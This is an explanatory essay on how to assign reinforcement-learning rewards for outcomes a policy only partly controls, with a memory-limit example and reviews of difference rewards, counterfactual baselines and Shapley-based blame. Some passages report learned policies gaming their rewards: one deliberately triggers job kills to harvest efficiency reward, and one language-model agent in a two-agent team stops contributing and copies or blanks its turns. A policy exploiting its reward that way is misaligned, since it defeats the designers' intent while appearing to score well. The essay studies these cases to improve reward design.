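# Rewarding a learned policy for outcomes it only partly controls

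## Events with more than one cause: the problem and the choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions that change its surroundings and learns from the numerical score it receives. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) call this score the reward, and the program's learned rule for choosing actions the policy, in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody writes the policy's individual decisions by hand, and training pushes it towards whatever brings in more reward.

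People usually write the reward as a sum of terms, adding an amount for each piece of work finished and subtracting an amount for each failure. Difficulties start when a term refers to an event that the policy only partly controls. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program that tunes a mobile phone network and whose reward is minus the number of users who are short of bandwidth. That number depends on the tuning, but also on how many customers there are, where they are, whether a traffic accident has set them all calling, and the state of the atmosphere. The program receives the penalty whichever of these caused the shortage. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, add the examples of a dam controller,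 which sets the outflow but cannot control the rain, and a small investor whose trades do not move the share price.

When an event has more than one cause, anyone training a policy has to decide how much of the event to attribute to the policy and how much control over the event to give it.

### The vocabulary

A policy usually acts many times before anyone can tell whether it did well, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present to the end of the episode. Later rewards normally count for less. If r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

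r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ at 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. Because chance affects what follows an action, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal this way.

A return combines the consequences of many actions. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions, and whose, deserve the reward or penalty. A player who loses a chess game, for example, has one result and perhaps forty moves that could have caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to spread the credit for a success over the many decisions that led to it. Their survey covers credit over time for a single agent, not the related problem of which of several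 agents produced the reward. An event with more than one cause raises both problems. When a job on a computer fails, the cause may be something the policy did ten minutes earlier, somebody else's program, or both.

Some causes are exogenous, meaning that nothing the policy does affects them. Dietterich and colleagues define this exactly. Split the state of the world into two parts, x and e, and let a be the policy's action. The part x is exogenous if the probabilities for the next state (x′, e′) factor as

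P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The action appears only in the second factor, so it does not affect x. For the dam, rainfall is exogenous and the water level is not. Dietterich and colleagues also prove that when the reward is the sum of a part that depends on x alone and a part that depends on the rest, removing the x part does not change which policy is best, because that part contributes the same amount under every policy. The x part does add noise, which the learner needs many trials to average out. The definition of exogenous is stricter than the everyday sense of "outside the policy's control". A neighbouring program that reacts to the policy's actions is not exogenous, even if the policy has no authority over it.

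A common remedy for a noisy learning signal is to subtract a baseline, or reference value, from the return and learn only from the difference. The baseline can be the average return or an estimate that varies with the situation. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken, subtracting it does not change the expected policy update. It changes only the variance, which is how widely individual updates scatter around the expected one.

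A confounder influences both the action taken and the outcome, so the two are correlated beyond the action's effect. Unlike noise, this extra correlation does not average out with more data. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and the sprinkler and the rain each make the pavement slippery. Suppose the farmer looks up all the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes and notes how slippery the pavement was. Those days come disproportionately from certain seasons, so the result mixes the sprinkler's effect with the weather's, and more records of this kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. To decide how long to run the sprinkler, the farmer needs to know how slippery the pavement would be if the sprinkler were run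 for ten minutes regardless of season.

### A policy that sets memory limits

One example is a machine that runs many jobs at once, each with a memory limit. Once per interval, a policy chooses either a tight or a loose limit for one job. If the job needs more memory than its limit allows, the operating system kills it and the work is lost. The background workload, which is the activity the policy does not manage, can also make the whole machine run short of memory. The operating system may then kill the job even though it stayed within its limit.

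The policy loses 1 unit of reward each time the job is killed. Background pressure kills the job in 10% of intervals, whatever the policy does. A tight limit kills it in a separate 2%, but also saves memory, which earns the policy a reward of 0.01 per interval.

| Limit | Kills from background pressure | Kills from the limit | Value of memory saved | Expected reward per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
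| Loose | 10% | 0% | 0 | −0.10 |
| Tight | 10% | 2% | 0.01 | −0.12 + 0.01 = −0.11 |

Loose is the right choice, by 0.01. The memory that a tight limit saves is worth half of what its extra kills cost.

The policy has to learn this from a record in which most of the kills are unrelated to its choices. Over a hundred intervals there will be about ten kills under a loose limit and about twelve under a tight one. Chance alone can easily change either count by three, so it takes a great many intervals to tell the two limits apart. Subtracting a baseline of −0.10 would change the two averages to 0 and −0.01 but leave the gap between them the same.

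In this version, the background pressure is exogenous and there is no confounder, because the background rate is 10% under either limit. Small changes could break these conditions. If tight limits tended to coincide with a crowded machine, kills caused by the crowding would be attributed to the tight limits. The background rate would also no longer be fixed at 10% if another program responded to the limits the policy set.

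Both kinds of kill occur in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in isolated packages called containers. Each container has a memory request, which is the amount Kubernetes guarantees it, and a memory limit, which is the most it may use. According to *Containers Orchestration with Cost-Efficient Autoscaling in Cloud Computing Environments* (2018), a container that exceeds its limit may be killed. A container that exceeds its request but stays under its limit may also be killed if the whole machine runs out of memory, which can happen because of what other containers on the machine are doing.

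*Lifting the Fog of Uncertainties* (2023) reports a test of how memory allocation affects errors under such pressure. Researchers filled around 30% of a cluster's memory with artificial load and counted the errors in data-processing jobs under different allocation schemes. Two schemes that ignored memory constraints produced many errors, especially on memory-hungry jobs. Kubernetes' own mechanism ran out of memory least often, partly because it stopped launching new workers when memory was short, which also contributed to its poor performance. The allocator therefore made a real difference under pressure it had not created, but a penalty on kills would not account for the work left undone to avoid them.

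In *VERA*, the closest real counterpart to the example, Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026) trained a policy to set memory limits for scientific computing jobs. During training, the policy could raise or lower the limit by up to a tenth every two seconds. The largest of the reward's six components was a penalty of between 2 and 4 whenever the job's memory use exceeded the limit. By comparison, the efficiency reward was at most 1, for a step in which use was near 87% of the limit. The penalty depends only on the policy's own limit, so a kill caused by crowding elsewhere on the machine would never enter the reward. Even this narrower event has two causes, the limit set by the policy and the job's demand for memory.

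In a test of 100 runs, Pramono and colleagues logged the policy's memory limits but did not apply them, so every job ran under its original limit. The version that saved the most memory would have reclaimed 31.6% of the headroom (the gap between a job's original limit and its average use), and the job outgrew the policy's limit in one run. The standard Kubernetes recommender would have set too low a limit in 30 runs. These results are good evidence that the policy's limits tracked demand, but they don't show how the policy would perform on a crowded machine where its limits took effect and other things could also kill the job.

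### The choices

The event that a reward term penalises or rewards can go by the name of the charged event, which in the example is the kill. The designer has three options for the term:

- Charge in full. Every kill costs the policy 1, whatever brought it about.
- Charge a share. The policy pays only for its own contribution, which somebody has to compute. In the example an exact share would cover the extra 2% of kills under a tight limit and none of the 10%.
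- Omit the term. Kills do not enter the reward, and the 0.01 for saved memory is all that remains of it. Preventing kills becomes the business of something other than the reward.

The designer must also decide whether to give the policy an action that directly triggers the event it is penalised for, which here means the power to kill jobs. A good reason to grant this power is that a runaway job is better stopped before it brings down neighbouring jobs. Without it, the policy can affect kills only through the limits it sets. VERA's policy has no kill command, and the Linux component that handles memory shortages kills the jobs instead.

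The decision to give the policy a lever, here the ability to kill jobs, should be made together with the choice of reward, because each affects the other. In the example without a lever, the policy contributes to at most two of the twelve kills, so a penalty for a kill is poor evidence about its actions. Now suppose the policy can kill jobs and does so in a further 8% of intervals, still with a tight limit. There are then twenty kills in a hundred intervals, eight more than before, and the policy contributes to up to ten of them. Kills are now more closely tied to the policy's actions, so a full penalty for each one less often punishes it for something it didn't cause. But the lever that makes the policy more responsible for kills also lets it cause them directly, which is the main safety argument against granting one.

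The policy's incentive to use the lever depends on the reward. A dead job takes up no memory, so if the reward increases with saved memory and the designer has omitted the term for kills, nothing in the reward discourages killing a job to free its memory. Applying the full penalty subtracts 1 from the reward for each kill. In the example, this is far more than the reward for a single interval's saving, but savings that continue over many intervals can add up to more than 1.

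Even a policy with no kill command may learn this strategy. Pramono and colleagues noticed that their policy could earn more reward overall, despite the penalty for a kill, by cutting the limit sharply, triggering a kill, recovering slowly and then collecting the efficiency reward for a long time. They prevented this by ending the episode at the kill, so that no reward could follow it. The limit gives a policy a weak, indirect way to cause kills, so withholding the kill command reduces the problem without removing it.

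### Where the positions part

Each of these choices has serious arguments for it. Their effects are fairly easy to work out in the example, where the 10% is fixed and the kills are immediate. The disagreement is mostly about how closely real systems resemble the example, and it comes down to three questions.

1. Do the other controllers (any program, person or second policy that can also bring about the charged event) merely add noise to the signal, or do they bias it? The background kills in the example fall equally on tight and loose limits. An operator who steps in mainly when limits are tight would produce kills that do not.

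2. Which action should the policy pay for when the effect comes late? The example settles each choice within its own interval. A real job may fill its memory slowly and die long after the policy set the limit that mattered, with dozens of harmless decisions in between.

3. Does the policy learn to act on the other controllers? Suppose a scheduler moves neighbouring jobs away whenever one job comes close to its limit. A policy that pays for every kill could then lower its bill by keeping the job close to its limit, so that the scheduler clears the machine around it.

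## Charging the policy for the whole outcome

When a job is killed, its owner loses the same work whether the cause was a tight limit or a crowded machine. A reward that penalizes every kill in full therefore ranks policies in the same order the owner would.

Charging the policy for only its share of the outcome requires estimating what would have happened had it acted differently. A difference reward subtracts this estimate. The example stipulates that the kills split into 10% and 2%, but nobody running a real machine starts with those figures. If the estimate is wrong, the policy learns to maximise the wrong quantity, and more training won't correct the error.

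A full charge also covers harm that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose loose limits let the job grow until the whole machine runs short of memory, and the operating system then kills the job in an extra 3% of intervals. A designer who charges only for kills at the limit would treat these kills as background pressure. The policy would then earn 0 per interval for a loose limit and a net −0.01 for a tight one, so it would learn to choose loose. With every kill charged, loose earns −0.13 per interval and tight earns −0.11, so the policy would learn to choose tight, even though nobody had thought of the mechanism.

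The policy is penalized for ten kills in a hundred that it did nothing to cause. An employee could seriously object to this, but it matters less for a learned policy, because training responds to differences between actions, and a penalty that falls equally on every action doesn't change those differences.

### Why the undeserved penalties cancel

Split the return into a part G that depends on the policy's actions and a part B whose probability distribution is the same whatever the policy does. The expected return of a policy π is then

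J(π) = E[G | π] + E[B].

The second term is a constant, so the policy with the highest J is also the policy with the highest expected G.

Many training methods never compare whole policies in this way. They adjust the policy's parameters a little at a time along the policy gradient, which is the direction in which expected return rises fastest. To estimate it, they multiply the return that followed each action by ∇log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. The higher the return, the harder the push towards that action. In any situation s, the average contribution of B is

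E[B·∇log π(a|s)] = E[B|s] · Σₐ π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s) = E[B|s] · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = E[B|s] · ∇1 = 0.

The first step requires B and the action to be independent given the situation. The last step follows because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others by the same total.

The memory example shows the same result numerically. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses a tight limit. The gradient with respect to p weights the reward for each tight choice by 1/p and the reward for each loose choice by −1/(1−p). These weights cancel the probabilities of the two choices, so the average gradient is the reward for a tight limit minus the reward for a loose one. That is −0.11 − (−0.10) = −0.01, which slightly lowers p. Without background kills, the two rewards would be −0.01 and 0, and the average gradient would still be −0.01.

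The proof by Dietterich and colleagues that an exogenous reward doesn't affect which policy is best also covers sequences of decisions. It works backwards from the final step, where the exogenous reward is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice. The same then holds for each earlier step. The value of any situation is therefore the value of a process with no decisions in it plus the value of a smaller decision problem that contains everything the policy can influence.

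The result holds only if the reward is the sum of its two parts, as the example assumes. If a job can die only once in an interval, a tight limit can kill only jobs that the background has not already killed. At a background rate of 10%, it adds 1.8 percentage points of kills instead of 2. Above a background rate of 50%, it adds less than 1 point, and the memory it saves outweighs those kills, so the tight limit becomes the right choice. The theorem does not apply here because the background rate changes the value of the policy's actions. A full charge still leads to the right choice on either side of 50%, but a designer who had fixed the policy's share at 2% would miss the switch to the tight limit.

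### What the noise costs

The undeserved penalties cancel only on average, over many trials. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a car learning a route to work. Most of its travel time depends on other drivers, so a good route can take longer in heavy traffic than a bad one does in light traffic.

A standard formula from statistics puts a number on the delay. To distinguish two rates p₁ and p₂, each action needs roughly

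n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

trials. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With every kill in the record, the learner has to tell 12% from 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0900) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800 intervals for each limit.

If the record held only the kills that the limit caused, the learner would have to tell 2% from 0%:

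n = 7.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0004 ≈ 380 intervals for each limit.

The gap between the limits is 2 percentage points in both cases. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the scatter that the background adds.

These counts are enough only to show that tight limits kill more jobs. To learn whether tight limits are worse overall, the policy must also weigh the memory they save, which shrinks the gap from 0.02 to 0.01. Halving the gap quadruples the number of intervals needed, to about 15,000 for each limit with background kills included and about 1,500 without them.

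How long the trials take and how much work they destroy depend on where the policy is trained. VERA, the memory-limit policy described earlier, acted every two seconds during training. At that pace, 3,800 intervals take a little over two hours, though a simulator can run them much faster. On a live machine, the trials destroy real work. Running 3,800 intervals under a tight limit kills about 76 jobs that a loose limit would have spared, compared with about eight for 380 intervals. A realistic policy also faces many kinds of situations and may need a separate comparison for each.

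The same scatter also slows training, even though training algorithms don't run significance tests. Dietterich and colleagues show that Var/(δε²) trials, where Var is the variance of the return, are enough to estimate a policy's expected return to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A source of noise that doubles the variance therefore doubles the number of trials in this bound.

### Separating out the background

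If the background only adds noise, the designer could remove it before training. Write X for the exogenous part of the return and E for the part the policy influences. The variance of the full return is

Var(X + E) = Var(X) + Var(E) + 2·Cov(X, E),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two parts tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Removing X therefore lowers the bound exactly when Var(X) > −2·Cov(X, E). Unrelated parts always meet this condition. It fails when good luck in the background regularly coincides with poor results from the policy, because the total is then steadier than the policy's part alone.

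Often nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues wrote two algorithms that search a record of past steps for combinations of variables whose next values depend neither on the action nor on the rest of the state. A regression then predicts the reward from those combinations, and the learner trains on the reward minus this prediction.

They tested the method on the mobile phone network from the previous section, in a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The action was the signal threshold at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. Learners trained on the separated reward levelled off after 165 steps. By then, the learner trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to make the rest. Training on the full reward therefore took about 55% more steps, far less than the tenfold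 increase in the memory example.

A second experiment deliberately broke the covariance condition. In a small artificial system, Var(X) was 0.235 and −2·Cov(X, E) was 0.388, so adding the exogenous reward made the total less variable. Consistent with the theory, a learner given the true split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. Learners using the two search algorithms learned about as fast as the one trained on the full reward, apparently because the algorithms found further exogenous variation that the experimenters hadn't known about. In a third system, with 15 exogenous and 15 controllable variables, both algorithms clearly outperformed the full reward. All the learners in the two artificial systems would have needed much longer runs to find the best policy, so those results measure only the speed of early learning.

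Maran and colleagues obtain a larger theoretical gain by making a stronger assumption, that the learner already knows how its actions affect the part of the world it controls. A dam controller, for instance, knows how much each release lowers the water level and only has to learn about rainfall. Its actions don't affect the rain, so it doesn't need to experiment. They measure progress by regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with the best policy. For a standard algorithm, the main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the product of the numbers of exogenous states, controllable states and actions. For theirs, only the number of exogenous states remains under the root. With 20 water levels and five release settings, that makes the main term ten times smaller.

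The same idea can apply to memory limits. If a job's demand doesn't depend on its limit, an interval under a loose limit also shows whether a tight limit would have killed the job, so one observation informs the estimates for both actions.

### Keeping the charge and subtracting the luck

A designer can also leave the reward alone and improve the baseline, which is usually the average return from the current situation. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, show why this usual baseline works badly when outside events drive much of the result. In their example, a program assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers and sees only the length of each queue. The best policy is to choose the shorter one. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good choice, both queues grow and the return falls below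 the baseline, so the update discourages the good choice. Similarly, a quiet spell after a bad choice encourages the bad choice. A baseline that depends only on the queues can't correct for this, because the same queue lengths can precede either a burst or a quiet spell.

Mao and colleagues' baseline also depends on the outside events that came after the action. The policy can't use these events when it acts, but the training program can record them and compute the baseline after the episode ends. The learner then compares each return with the typical return for that situation and that run of arrivals.

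It may seem suspicious to let later events into the calculation, but the baseline adds no bias. For a situation s and a fixed sequence of outside events z, the baseline b(s, z) contributes

b(s, z) · Σₐ π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s) = b(s, z) · ∇1 = 0,

which is the same cancellation as before. It requires that, in a given situation, the action has no influence on the events that follow. Job arrivals meet this condition if customers don't react to the program's choices. A scheduler that responds to the policy's memory limits doesn't, and a baseline that included the scheduler's moves could subtract part of the policy's own effect.

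In the memory example, the training program could record whether fatal background pressure occurred in each interval and set the baseline to −1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Every kill still lowers the policy's reward by 1. Subtracting the baseline leaves only the kills caused by the limit in the update, so the comparison needs about 380 intervals instead of 3,800. This method also tolerates errors better than a computed share, which can teach the policy the wrong choice if it is mistaken. If the record misses some of the background pressure, but equally often under either limit, the resulting kills remain in the update as noise and the policy learns the right choice more slowly.

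In the two-server example, the new baseline cut the variance of the policy gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%. Only the policy trained with it came close to always choosing the shorter queue. On a harder server problem and on choosing the quality of streamed video, the new baseline raised test reward by 25% to 33%. Policies trained with it also beat the best hand-written rule, unlike those trained with the standard baseline. Mao and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk in a random wind, run across floating tiles and follow a moving target, with gains ranging from 25% to a threefold improvement. All these tests used sequences of events that did not appear in training.

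In theory, the noise from charging the policy for the whole outcome only slows training. In these experiments, the noisier training also ended with worse policies, so a designer with a limited training budget shouldn't count on the noise averaging out.

The baseline is hard to learn because it depends on a long sequence of events. Mao and colleagues first tried a neural network that reads such sequences, but it brought no significant improvement. They then ran the policy several times against the same sequence and learned the typical return for that sequence, which worked. One version trains a separate network for each of ten sequences. Another trains a single network that adapts to a new sequence using half of its runs and supplies the baseline for the other half, so that no run helps to set its own baseline. Both versions need events that the training program can repeat. For memory limits,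 that means replaying recorded background workloads in a simulator or on a test machine, because conditions on a production machine never repeat exactly.

### Teams in which one agent stops contributing

The main objection to charging a policy for the whole outcome comes from the case of teams of agents that learn together. A shared reward gives every agent the team's full result, so each agent's reward also depends on what its teammates do. An agent can do almost nothing and still receive the full reward if a teammate does the work.

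*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour in a team of two language models working on mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, the other carries out the steps, and they take turns until they reach an answer. Both agents use the same underlying model with different instructions. The existing training method, ReMA, scores only the final answer and gives every turn the same credit for it.

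Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's access to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant that the turn had contributed little. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. During ReMA training, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The second agent had started copying or summarising the planner's messages, or leaving its turn blank.

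| Average score over seven mathematics benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Team without training | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Team trained on the shared reward | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent trained alone | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Team trained with Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Training on the shared reward improved the team on average, but the trained pair performed worse than a single agent. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smaller team's score fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This difference of three problems in 500 is much weaker evidence than the measurements of influence. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 but only partly restored the second agent's influence.

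Zhang and colleagues attribute the idleness largely to ReMA's training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution to the update by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, then, other things being equal, training reinforces each turn of the shorter one twice as strongly, and so favours whatever ends the conversation sooner. Blank and copied turns do that, and early in training the conversations that contained them were indeed shorter. Zhang and colleagues add that when both conversations fail, the shorter one receives a milder penalty. That seems to be a mistake, since dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty per turn larger. The formula should therefore favour short successes but penalise short failures more, so it explains the idleness less completely than they claim.

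To remedy this, they drop the division by the number of turns and add credit for influence. They estimate a turn's influence by removing it from the conversation, measuring the effect on the next turn, and averaging over turns that express a similar idea. They also let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, and reward it for doing so when this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

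Zhang and colleagues then removed each part of the remedy in turn. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, the smaller model scored 52.34 with the full remedy. Its score fell to 47.85 when they restored the division, to 45.31 when they removed the influence credit, and to 50.58 when they removed the restart reward. The influence credit added more than any other part even though the division was already gone, which suggests that a shared outcome reward trains a team poorly even when the training formula is sound.

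The objection is weaker for the memory policy, because the background workload isn't a partner learning from the same reward. The nearest equivalent would be a second controller that rescued every job the policy had given too little memory, so that bad limits never led to a kill or lowered the policy's reward. The remedy also doesn't replace the reward for the whole outcome. A turn can change what follows for the worse, so Zhang and colleagues add their influence credit to the reward for the final answer.

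## Charging the policy for its share

Under a tight limit there are about twelve kills in a hundred intervals, and the policy causes two of them. A designer who thinks it wrong to penalize the policy for all twelve has two options, both called "fractional attribution". One is to cut the penalty for every kill to a sixth. The other is to find out what caused each kill and apply the full penalty only to the two that the limit caused. Under a tight limit the total penalty is 2 either way, but the two methods train different policies.

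### A fixed fraction or a share by cause

| Charge | Loose limit, reward per interval | Tight limit, reward per interval | Better limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every kill | −0.100 | −0.110 | Loose, by 0.010 |
| 1/6 for every kill | −0.017 | −0.010 | Tight, by 0.007 |
| 1 for each kill at the job's own limit | 0 | −0.010 | Loose, by 0.010 |

The fixed fraction goes wrong because it reduces the penalty for every kill, including the two that the policy could have avoided. Over a hundred intervals, the total penalty for those two kills is now a third of a unit, while the reward for the memory saved is still one unit. In general, if c is the penalty per kill, the tight limit's advantage per interval is 0.01 − 0.02c, which is positive whenever c is below one half.

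Charging only a fraction c of the penalty doesn't reduce the noise either. It multiplies both the gap between the two limits' averages and the scatter around each average by c. The c² then cancels in the formula for the number of trials, so the learner still needs about 3,800 intervals to detect that tight limits kill more jobs. Dividing the whole reward by six, including the saved memory, would restore the right choice, but only because that changes nothing except the units. Uncertainty about what killed a job isn't a good reason to reduce the penalty, though a designer may have others.

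Charging by cause keeps the loose limit ahead by 0.01 and cuts the 3,800 intervals to about 380. It requires a label for the cause of each kill, which is often available because exceeding a job's own limit and exhausting the whole machine are different events. VERA's penalty already makes this distinction.

### Comparing with what would have happened

A label works when each event has one cause that someone can read off. The difference reward, which Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 1999, needs no labels. It is the system's reward minus what the system would have earned without the agent's action:

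D = G(a, others) − G(d, others).

The agent's reward is D = G(a) − G(d), where G is the reward of the whole system, a is the action the agent took, and d is a default action that stands for doing nothing. G(d) is the same whatever the agent does, so a change of action that raises D raises G by the same amount. D therefore ranks the agent's actions in the same order as G, but removes most of the luck in G.

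With the loose limit as the default, if background pressure would kill the job under both limits, the two deaths cancel and D is 0.01 for the memory a tight limit saves. If only the tight limit would kill the job, D is −1 + 0.01 = −0.99. Over a hundred intervals, D is −0.99 in two and 0.01 in the other 98, so its average is −0.01, which is the true gap between the limits.

The deaths cancel only if both runs in the comparison use the same sequence of chance events, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. If the designer reran the interval with fresh background pressure, the job might die in one run and survive in the other for reasons unrelated to the limit. The variance of the difference in kills would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.20, which would bring back all the noise of the full charge. In Moghaddasi's simulator, independent draws made the variance of the difference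 reward 934 times larger. They also made 46.9% of the agents' contributions negative, even though the agents could not make the fire worse.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, explains when a replay measures an action's effect. The replay must restore the same state before each action, then continue both branches with the same policy, horizon, scoring and rules for handling randomness. The average difference is then an unbiased estimate of the effect under those conditions. Changing the default or the horizon changes the quantity being estimated, so "the policy's share" has no meaning until the designer has fixed both.

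Old records are a poor substitute because, as Zhang proves, a log of situations, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. In a version of the proof about memory limits, an earlier program chose tight limits half the time, based on a signal nobody recorded, and no job died. Loose limits may always have been safe, while a tight limit would have killed every job that got a loose one. Or tight limits may always have been safe, while a loose limit would have killed every job that got a tight one. The log is the same in both cases. But compared with giving every job a loose limit, giving every job a tight one would raise the share of jobs killed by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second.

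### Harm to the neighbours

A penalty that covers only kills at the job's own limit leaves out the policy's effects on other jobs. Suppose a loose limit again lets the job grow until the machine runs short of memory, but the operating system now kills a neighbouring job, and this happens in an extra 4% of intervals. As before, the policy receives no penalty for these kills, so it learns to choose the loose limit.

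Now suppose G counts every job on the machine and the default is a loose limit. Choosing a tight limit instead lowers G by 0.02 through kills of the job itself, raises it by 0.04 by preventing kills of neighbouring jobs, and raises it by 0.01 for memory. The difference reward is +0.03, so the policy learns to choose the tight limit.

Charging the policy in full for every death on the machine would also eventually lead to the tight limit. Suppose there are fifty neighbours and background pressure kills each independently in 10% of intervals. About five jobs then die per interval whatever the policy does, and the learner has to detect a difference of 0.02 deaths against that background. By the same formula as before, it needs roughly 180,000 intervals under each limit. With shared luck, the difference reward needs about 1,100 intervals, each run under both limits, because deaths that happen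 under both limits cancel out.

Difference rewards cover as much harm as the full charge, with not much more noise than the labelled penalty, which is the best argument for choosing them over either. But they can only be used if someone is able to run the machine twice.

### Learning the comparison instead of running it

Most designers cannot restore a live system to an earlier moment. As Moghaddasi recounts, Tumer and Agogino could compute difference rewards for air traffic control in 2007 because they had a simulator, which they ran once more for each agent. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, a method from 2018, replaces the extra runs with a prediction. It trains a critic, a model that estimates the return Q that will follow from a given set of actions. An agent's credit, which COMA calls its counterfactual advantage, is

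A(a) = Q(a, others) − Σ_b π(b)·Q(b, others),

where the sum runs over all the actions b that the agent could have taken, each weighted by the probability π(b) that its policy would choose it. The agent's own average behaviour takes the place of the fixed default.

If the memory policy chooses a tight limit 20% of the time and the critic is exact, the average is 0.2 × (−0.11) + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.102. A tight limit then gets a credit of −0.008 and a loose one gets +0.002. Luck in any particular interval doesn't affect either figure, and computing them doesn't require a second run.

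They need a very good critic. A critic that overestimates the tight limit by 0.02 and gets the loose limit exactly right would still predict returns decently, since they swing between 0 and about −1 from one interval to the next. But it would give the tight limit the higher credit. The data may do little to correct this error, because the critic learns each time only from the action the agent took. It has to infer the value of the tight limit from the occasions when the agent chose it, and a policy that almost always chooses the loose limit provides few of those.

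### Dividing one kill between two causes

The difference reward asks about one party at a time, and its answers need not add up. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides a total so that they do. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the parties in the set S are present. Party i's share is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the n parties could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

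summed over every set S that leaves i out. With two parties, that is half of what i adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds when it comes second.

Two jobs might each be killed under a tight limit during a burst of background pressure. Either the limit or the burst alone would have killed the first job, but the second was killed only because they coincided.

| | Difference reward: limit | Difference reward: background | Shapley value: limit | Shapley value: background |
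|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cause sufficed | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both causes were needed | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The entries are charges for one death. The difference reward charges nobody for the first death and charges twice for the second. The Shapley value charges for each death once, as most people would expect.

However, a training signal has a different purpose from a bill. Loosening the limit would not have saved the first job, so a charge of zero correctly makes the policy indifferent. Loosening it would have saved the second job, so the policy should receive the full penalty. The Shapley charge is only half that, which is the break-even point found earlier. If every one of the 2% of kills under a tight limit were of the second kind, the Shapley charge would come to 0.01 per interval, the same as the value of the memory saved, and the policy would have no reason to prefer the right limit.

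The zeros in the first row become a problem when the other cause is also a learner, such as a second policy that controls the background jobs. Neither policy can save the job by changing alone, so neither receives a signal to change, even though they could save it together. Moghaddasi cites a variant of the difference reward, called D++, for tasks that give a reward only when several agents act together. D++ measures how the team's score would change if there were more copies of the agent. A Shapley charge of one half would also push both policies toward saving the job.

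(Shapley values can also divide credit among the moments of an episode, a use that belongs with effects that come late.)

### No division of blame has every good property

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, systematically compared rules for assigning blame to agents. They wanted to hold agents accountable after the fact and did not address training, but their results are relevant to any designer who wants to use a share of the blame as a reward. They start from the team's loss, the gap between the best return the team could have achieved and the return it got. For each group of agents, they calculate how much of that loss the group could have recovered by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs. A rule then converts these amounts into blame for each agent.

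The simplest rule, marginal contribution, assigns each agent blame equal to the loss it could have recovered alone. This rule is closely related to the difference reward, and the total blame it assigns can exceed the loss. The total can also exceed the loss under the Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all groups equally. Three rules never assign more total blame than the loss: the Shapley value, a very conservative rule that caps each group's blame at what that group could have recovered, and a new rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues call average participation. Only the Shapley value is efficient in general, meaning that the total blame always equals the loss.

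They then prove that efficiency comes at a price. No rule can combine it with these three properties:

- Agents whose contributions are equal receive equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing to the loss receives none.
- An agent never receives more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, with the others unchanged.

The conflict appears in a small example in which a memory policy works alongside a scheduler and the best possible score is 10. In the first case, the memory policy makes a mistake that lowers the score to 0, but either party could have restored the 10 by acting differently. Their positions are identical, so each takes 5 of the blame for the loss of 10. In the second case, the memory policy makes a different mistake that lowers the score to 2, and the scheduler could have done nothing about it. An efficient rule must therefore put the whole loss of 8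 on the memory policy, whose blame rises from 5 to 8 even though it has done better.

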